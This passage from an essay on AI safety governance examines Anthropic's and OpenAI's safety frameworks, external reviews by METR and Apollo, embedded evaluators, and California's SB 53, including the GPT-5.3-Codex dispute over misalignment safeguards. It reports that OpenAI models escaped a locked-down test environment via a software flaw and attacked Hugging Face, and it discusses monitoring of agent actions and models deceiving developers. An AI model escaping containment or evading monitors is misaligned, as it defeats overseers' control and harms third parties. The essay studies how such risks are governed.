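### Explaining a weaker safeguard in public

A company can also commit to explaining its safeguards regularly. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to that description or report any noteworthy change. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and disclose any Roadmap goals it missed. These rules are meant to extend the effect Karnofsky noticed after the ASL-3 report, when staff hesitated to loosen filters because they would have to defend the change in public. The rules don't forbid any particular change, so the company can still make sensible ones.

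Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* probably describes the same gap.

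The public may have learned of this gap only because Anthropic had to account for its safeguards. But Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it issued its previous rating, so the explanation it gave then was wrong. Regular reports make it harder for a company to hide a shortfall it knows about, but they help with one it hasn't found only if writing them leads someone to check.

The August report also helped readers judge a change to the threshold for new kinds of weapons. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its models might significantly help relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold, which requires a model to replace scarce experts. The new wording could therefore affect a decision about current models, although those models may not have crossed the old threshold either, because it also required damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

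### Listing every change

Readers can only criticise an amendment they know about. Zhu found that companies' accounts of their amendments leave out many material changes. He proposes an "enumeration duty", which would require companies to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Readers should be able to check every entry against the text. Neither California's law nor the European Union's code of practice includes such a duty.

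For example, Anthropic's vague note in May about its threshold for new weapons would have become two entries, one listing the lower level of damage as a strengthening and the other listing the requirement that a model replace scarce experts as a weakening.

A long explanation does not replace such a list. In Zhu's eight comparisons, companies that published more separate items tended to leave out a smaller share of the changes (rank correlation −0.58). The correlation between word count and the share left out was weaker (−0.24). Eight cases are too few for firm estimates, but the result makes sense because a company can write thousands of words about one decision and ignore fifty others.

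Marked-up copies are the easiest way to show every change, and Anthropic has published several. But they don't indicate which edits matter or whether an edit strengthens a commitment. A company could hide an important deletion among hundreds of stylistic changes, so readers need both the marked-up copy and the list.

Companies also have to keep old versions of their frameworks available. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file with an edited one under the same version number, and two of those edits were material. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, monitors companies' policy pages for edits like these. Zhu recommends that researchers state which version of a framework they scored, because otherwise a company can keep the credit for a promise it has deleted.

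Disclosure doesn't stop a company from changing a rule just before it would have to comply. Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy no later than the day the policy takes effect. The company can therefore amend a safeguard requirement and release a model under the new text on the same day. A waiting period for weaker rules would make this harder. If the period were 30 days, Anthropic's insider rule of 14 May 2025 would not have applied until 13 June. The company would have had to meet the old standard when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, delay the release by three weeks, or admit an exception.

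A company could get a similar result by promising to judge each model under the version in force when testing begins. OpenAI judged Astra this way in practice. Either rule should let stronger requirements take effect immediately, which is another reason to record the direction of each change. But a waiting period can also keep a bad requirement in force, such as a test that researchers have just found to be useless. If a model fails such a test, the company could publish its reasons for releasing the model anyway.

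### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

A company that lists every change and explains every safeguard still judges its own arguments. Anthropic has the clearest rules for external review. A reviewer receives the Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who do the review can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people cannot have relatives, partners or housemates who work there.

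Anthropic has to obtain such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one or if a report on models past its threshold for automated AI research is heavily redacted. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is heavily redacted. Anthropic made the research threshold harder to cross in July, which also made a compulsory review less likely.

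Karnofsky has said the requirement should ideally start somewhat earlier. But he defends the caution, arguing that few suitable reviewers exist and that Anthropic would have little recourse against an unreasonable one. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with reviewers would encourage new organisations to take up review work.

The Trust had not asked for a review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that the Trust should at least ask for a review of the next one.

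Anthropic has also sought reviews that its policy did not require. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early one, and METR (2026) reviewed a similar report about Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research is the clearest example of what an outsider with access can find.

Most of Anthropic's tests of research ability had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a probability below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

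Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic asked them what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also criticised the survey's title and wording, which might have encouraged answers that would let Anthropic rule out the capability. It recommended adding an option for probabilities below 1%.

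METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The review therefore made a weak argument harder to defend but gave no reason to withdraw the model. METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey.

The review also came late. METR started on 6 March and published its findings on 8 May. The findings did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Even if METR had rejected the conclusion, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would have made the final decision. A review can influence a release only if the company waits for it. Anthropic has said only that it will try to have reviews finished before its board and the Trust see the report.

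Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. It didn't, and it removed nothing from the text, but a veto can weaken the deterrent even if the company never uses it. In the earlier example of a company weighing its options, reinterpreting the plan is the company's best option unless the chance of exposure exceeds 80%. If a reviewer would detect a bad judgement 90% of the time, but the company would allow publication in only 80% of those cases, the chance of exposure is 72%, so the company would still reinterpret its plan.

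METR wants companies to be able to remove only sensitive information from outside reviewers' findings. Anthropic's July 2026 policy moves toward this for formal reviews by letting reviewers publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. In its 2025 comparison, SaferAI found that no company promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings. It also found that audits mostly checked whether companies followed their procedures, as Anthropic's annual audit still does.

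METR has also tried to tell readers when redactions matter. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers cannot verify this, but a company that removes an embarrassing fact can no longer expect the reviewer to stay silent about the omission.

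### Evaluators inside the companies

Reviewers who read a finished report rely on the company having looked in the right places. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Such tests also reveal little about company practices, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to alarms. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

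In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators this kind of access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. By the end of November, both companies had begun to bring evaluators in, but on different terms.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators.

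The independence of Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, is open to doubt. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture could therefore lose more than its evaluation fee if it reports a critical finding. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has been discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

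OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought highly of the four organisations but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a weaker commitment, the voluntary accord that leading AI companies had signed at the White House. This resembles rewriting a safety requirement, because OpenAI appears to have kept its word if the public remembers only the weaker promise. Mowshowitz hoped that this first phase would lead to fuller access.

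Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI fired three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may learn less from staff, whether or not the firings were justified.

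Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims by the developer and publish the results. This would work well with safety cases, which OpenAI now requires during training. Suppose OpenAI argues that a training run is safe partly because monitors cover every action its agents take. An evaluator could sample the records and find that 3% of the actions were unmonitored. OpenAI could no longer call the claim true, and if it argued that another safeguard filled the gap, readers could see that this argument was new.

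A safety case that only the company reads offers much less protection, because executives can revise the argument after a failure without anyone outside knowing. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not affect decisions. One remedy would be for the company to answer each disputed claim in writing before it continues training or releases the model. The company could still go ahead, but it could not later claim to have been unaware of the objection.

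### Boards, trustees and staff

Employees can detect a bad judgement before an evaluator arrives. Anthropic lets them report possible violations of its policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's chain of command. A report about the officer must also reach a board member. Every quarter, the board receives a summary of all reports, including those Anthropic found unsubstantiated. Anthropic promises to protect people who report, and its agreements with former employees cannot prevent them from raising safety concerns publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might violate the policy.

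These rules make it harder for a few executives to reinterpret a requirement in private. So does the need for board and Trust approval when a Risk Report relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. The 200 or more employees who receive the full Risk Report can also compare it with the public version and complain if important information is missing.

There is little public evidence that these checks have changed a decision. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024 and found that some evaluations had omitted basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason before answering or choosing the best of several attempts. Such omissions can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic thought the risk was low and began tracking the omissions. In the same review, it found the late evaluation and the missing safety buffer, and it responded to both by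 relaxing the requirement.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety staff's tests, which suggests that these staff can influence a release, but the company also had commercial reasons to hold it back. Some internal checks may work without the public seeing them, for example if executives drop a bad idea because they expect the board to object. Companies could provide better evidence of whether these checks work by publishing how many reports of possible violations they received, how many they confirmed and what they changed as a result.

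### Following the letter of the plan

Karnofsky worries that employees will satisfy only the wording of a rule they find unreasonable, and this could happen with several of these proposals. For example, a company that has to pass 59 drills could train its staff to recognise drills, and one that has to list every change could produce a list so long that nobody reads it.

The danger is greatest when the company chooses the test, runs it and marks the result. If an outside team designs the drills and keeps them secret, the easiest way to pass may be to get better at stopping attacks. The plan should state the purpose of each test, so that a reviewer can report when the company passes but the safeguard still doesn't do its job. If the company fails a test but believes that the safeguard serves its purpose, it should have to publish that argument as an exception, and the failure should stay on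 the record.

This would let the company use its judgement, but not to erase a bad result. For example, Anthropic could still have stopped checking training data, but it would have had to show a reviewer that the checks were unnecessary.

Numerical thresholds also work poorly for dangers that nobody knows how to measure. For example, nobody can yet set a convincing pass mark for whether a model has hidden goals, and a bad one could give false reassurance. A written argument that outsiders try to refute is probably better for such dangers. But where a company can measure a safeguard directly, such as by how long it takes to stop an attack, there is little reason to accept a promise to act "rapidly" instead of a number.

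These measures don't help much when the missing safeguard would take years to build. Better rules can make it embarrassing for a company to pretend it has met the requirement for that safeguard, but the company can still amend the requirement openly and accept the criticism. Evaluators could make the danger clearer to the public, but they could not order the company to stop under these voluntary arrangements.

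## Laws that bind companies to their published frameworks

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves. The European Union also requires leading developers to have a framework, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Williams and Freund point out that all three build on policies that companies first published voluntarily.

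### What SB 53 requires

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table summarises these duties, based on the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). (AGORA is an online collection of AI laws.)

| Duty | What a large developer must do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
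| Publish a framework | Describe its approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of outside assessors | The developer decides how strict each threshold and safeguard is |
| Follow the framework | Comply with its own text or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation | Only the state's Attorney General can sue |
| Justify changes | Publish a materially modified framework and a justification within 30 days | The justification need not persuade anyone |
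| Report on each new model | Summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators by the day of release | The developer chooses the tests |
| Avoid false statements | Make no materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or compliance | The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |

The law lists topics the framework must cover but sets hardly any standards. A developer must describe how it applies safeguards to dangerous models, and a promise to apply "appropriate" ones might satisfy this requirement.

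The list of topics still constrains companies somewhat, because the law itself defines catastrophic risk. The definition covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets for severe harm. It also includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight and help with radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's 2026 RSP leaves out all of these, so Anthropic could not rely on that policy alone to cover everything in the law.

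The 30-day rule allows a company to act on a change to its framework before publishing or explaining it. The hypothetical company with the 1,000-hour test could cut the requirement to 300 hours on Monday, release its model on Tuesday and publish the new text four weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the company had to follow the version that was public at the time of release, but the law does not specify which version applies.

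The good-faith exemption applies only to statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own promise can still owe a fine for breaking it. The amount depends on how serious the violation is.

### A small fine and a single enforcer

For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so if a company sells a model for 100 days without a filter it promised, a court might find one violation or many.

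Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. They also removed a requirement for audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. According to an earlier Assembly analysis, the audits would have started in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The removal is listed among the amendments in a later California Legislature analysis.

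Legislators also decided not to let the Attorney General update the law's key definitions, such as "frontier model". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a state department will instead recommend updates, which take effect only if the Legislature adopts them. Even with the dropped power, the Attorney General could not have decided what a company means by "meaningful uplift" or "robust". An unclear promise gets a binding interpretation only if the Attorney General sues and a court rules on what the promise means.

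A lawsuit could still matter much more than the fine. In the earlier example of a company choosing the least burdensome response, doubling the loss from exposure halved the chance of exposure needed to deter a bad judgement. A $1 million fine would hardly double that loss for a large developer, but a court ruling that it had broken the law might.

SB 53 also makes violations more likely to be exposed. Employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks can report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and their employer may not retaliate. This covers violations of the company's own framework, so these employees can report executives who disregard a failed test. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators removed contractors from this protection. Outside evaluators who work inside a company will probably not have it either, since they are not the company's employees.

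Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so the public cannot read them.

### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The first well-known dispute over a framework under SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, so it applied the High rating as a precaution.

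The Preparedness Framework lists safeguards for models rated High in cybersecurity, including protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". This protection is meant to stop a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work from causing severe harm while the company's staff use it.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without this protection. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company argued that a model needed the protection only if it had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

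OpenAI did not claim that its safeguards were already adequate. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but it checked their activity only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that such monitoring cannot prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal use. So whether OpenAI had kept its promise depended mainly on what the framework required and what the model could do.

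### Two readings of one table

OpenAI's framework lists risks in one column of a table and safeguards in the next. In the risk column, OpenAI warns that models able to get around its technical controls could undermine its oversight "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. In the safeguard column, it requires protection against misalignment but does not mention autonomy.

The critics' reading fits the wording of the safeguard better. It also has a sensible purpose, because a company may not know how autonomous its model is. OpenAI's reading makes sense if the danger arises only when a model can act alone for long periods, since the safeguard would then have little purpose for a model that can't.

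Another table in the framework, in its entry on long-range autonomy, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. Read literally, this would have applied to every model OpenAI had treated as High in biology since July 2025. But because the sentence appears under long-range autonomy, it may apply only to models with that ability.

In its system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written before the dispute, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but qualified this with "probably". The wording therefore favours the critics, though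 not decisively.

OpenAI's factual claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy was weaker than its reading of the text. The company had no robust test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on its own experts' judgement and on substitutes such as a test of how well models use a command line. It had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

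Some of the evidence in the system card pointed towards autonomy. In OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The American government's AI testing centre found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in a demanding test by Irregular that required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research found that it rarely acted deceptively, although a model can be autonomous and still rarely misbehave.

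OpenAI's definitions also overlap. A model can qualify as High in cybersecurity by automating an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target, which requires much of what OpenAI calls long-range autonomy. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, so it had little reason to be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

### Who could overrule OpenAI?

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 does not require courts to accept a company's reading of its own framework, and it sets no rules for interpreting one. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the critics, but they also tend to resolve doubts about a penalty in favour of the party facing it.

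A court would also have to decide whether OpenAI's note, published on the day of the release, interpreted the framework or materially changed it. If such a note can define what a promise means, any company can narrow a safeguard requirement on the day the requirement applies. If the note was a material change, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a modified framework with a justification. The framework still contained the disputed wording on 1 September, when OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under it.

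Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Clarifying it would have been easy and would have let critics object to the narrower promise before OpenAI relied on it.

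### The argument after Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 reopened the dispute. OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which reportedly worked independently for days. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High in cybersecurity. Johnston argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

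OpenAI could no longer use its February argument for the newer models, so even on its own reading, using them internally at a large scale required the protection. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous five months earlier.

Several experts also thought the models had reached the Critical level, which would have called for a halt in development. The models had escaped a locked-down test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw and then attacked another company. Johnston thought a plain reading of the framework would make them Critical, but he saw room for doubt. One route to the Critical level requires a model to develop attacks "of all severity levels", and the break-in might not have included the most severe kind, such as taking full control of an operating system.

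OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Two weeks later it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. If the duty to halt begins when a model becomes Critical, a company that takes weeks to decide may already be breaking its promise, but if the duty begins when the company rules that the model is Critical, the company controls the date. Under SB 53, the answer depends on the framework's wording. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards when a model "reaches" the threshold but also lets OpenAI determine whether it has.

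On 4 August, several state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in itself, criticising the company for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was secure (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Attorneys general can pressure a company this way without interpreting its framework, but only California's can sue under SB 53.

OpenAI may not have had to report the attack under SB 53, which requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit doesn't count. OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a software flaw during a cybersecurity test, so lawyers could dispute whether this was deception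 and whether the test was designed to elicit it.

### Anthropic's second framework

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties, separate from its better-known RSP. A company with two documents could make ambitious promises in one and be legally bound only by modest promises in the other.

There are innocent reasons to keep the RSP separate from the framework that SB 53 requires. SB 53 covers dangers that the RSP leaves out, and lawyers would probably object to an experimental policy if every missed promise could lead to a fine. Anthropic published five versions of the RSP between February and July 2026, and it might have been slower to try new ideas if each had created a legal duty.

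But outsiders can check the voluntary RSP more easily than the compliance framework. Anthropic keeps old versions of the RSP online and has published marked-up copies of several revisions. The compliance framework lists the changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier texts from the site that hosts it, so readers cannot check the listed changes against the texts themselves. In the compliance framework, Anthropic also promises a justification within 30 days of any material update, which is almost exactly what SB 53 requires.

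If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, the Attorney General could not have fined Anthropic for breaking its RSP promise to pause. In that case, Anthropic also had no legal duty to justify dropping the promise in February 2026, although it explained its decision at length.

SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the RSP, so a court could still decide that the RSP is binding whatever Anthropic calls it. The ban on false statements also covers any claim about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Even if the RSP is legally voluntary, Anthropic therefore could not knowingly tell the public that it was following the RSP when it was not.

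The status of OpenAI's promises is a little clearer. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for the new laws, builds on its Preparedness Framework. In the February dispute, OpenAI defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework and said that it complied with SB 53. In the statements Nolan reported, OpenAI did not dispute that the law applied to that document. Even so, Nolan's February article described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, while her July article called the Preparedness Framework voluntary.

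### Do penalties reward vague promises?

A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises 1,000 hours of testing without a general bypass, and another promises "robust testing". Both release a model after a tester finds a general bypass at 400 hours. The first company has plainly broken its framework, while the second can argue that 400 hours of testing was robust. The first therefore faces the greater legal risk under SB 53, even though it made the better promise.

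*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* says it is legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework under SB 53, and warns that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify. The frameworks it examined already contained a lot of this language before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not create the problem, but it could discourage companies from fixing it.

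What companies did in 2026 suggests this incentive but doesn't prove it. In June, five months after the law took effect, xAI removed its numerical limit on dishonesty. Violations of that limit would have been easy to prove. If the document was xAI's legal framework and the change was material, xAI had to publish a justification within 30 days, but Zhu found none. However, xAI had already weakened another promise in 2025, before the law applied, so it may have been continuing a habit.

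OpenAI responded differently to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, promising to state more clearly that its requirement for misalignment safeguards depends on a model's long-range autonomy. This change would make the commitment more precise, but narrower than critics had interpreted it. A legal threat can therefore lead a company to clarify its framework in a way that reduces what it has to do.

The $1 million fine gives a large company little reason to delete a promise it finds useful. Larger fines would give companies more reason to keep their promises, but also more reason to avoid making enforceable ones.

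### Minimum content and audits

A law can weaken this incentive by requiring specific content. If every company has to state a pass mark for its safeguards, none can reduce its legal risk by leaving it out.

The EU's rules go further in this direction than SB 53. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. These include criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. SaferAI's researchers compared twelve frameworks and scored every company below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, so all of them would have to improve if this rule were applied seriously. The researchers also argue that an explicit tolerance makes it easier to see when a company weakens its standards.

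Signatories must keep a changelog and send each framework update to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. A regulator that receives the framework can ask questions without waiting for a critic to notice a problem. This helps the public less than California's publication requirement does, unless the company also publishes the framework.

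Under minimum content rules, companies no longer benefit from being vague, but they can still benefit from committing to weak standards. A company that must state how much risk it accepts could choose a 5% annual chance of catastrophe instead of 0.1%. Journalists, customers and competitors could at least compare that number with others, and executives might find it hard to defend. But someone with authority would have to reject it before the rule could improve the company's safeguards.

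Audits could help if auditors judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The audits that California dropped would have checked whether companies followed their own protocols, so a company with a vague protocol could have passed easily. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If auditors there are allowed to examine only procedures, they could confirm that the right executive signed an adequacy decision, but not that the decision was sound. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House is voluntary, so they face no legal penalty for breaking it.
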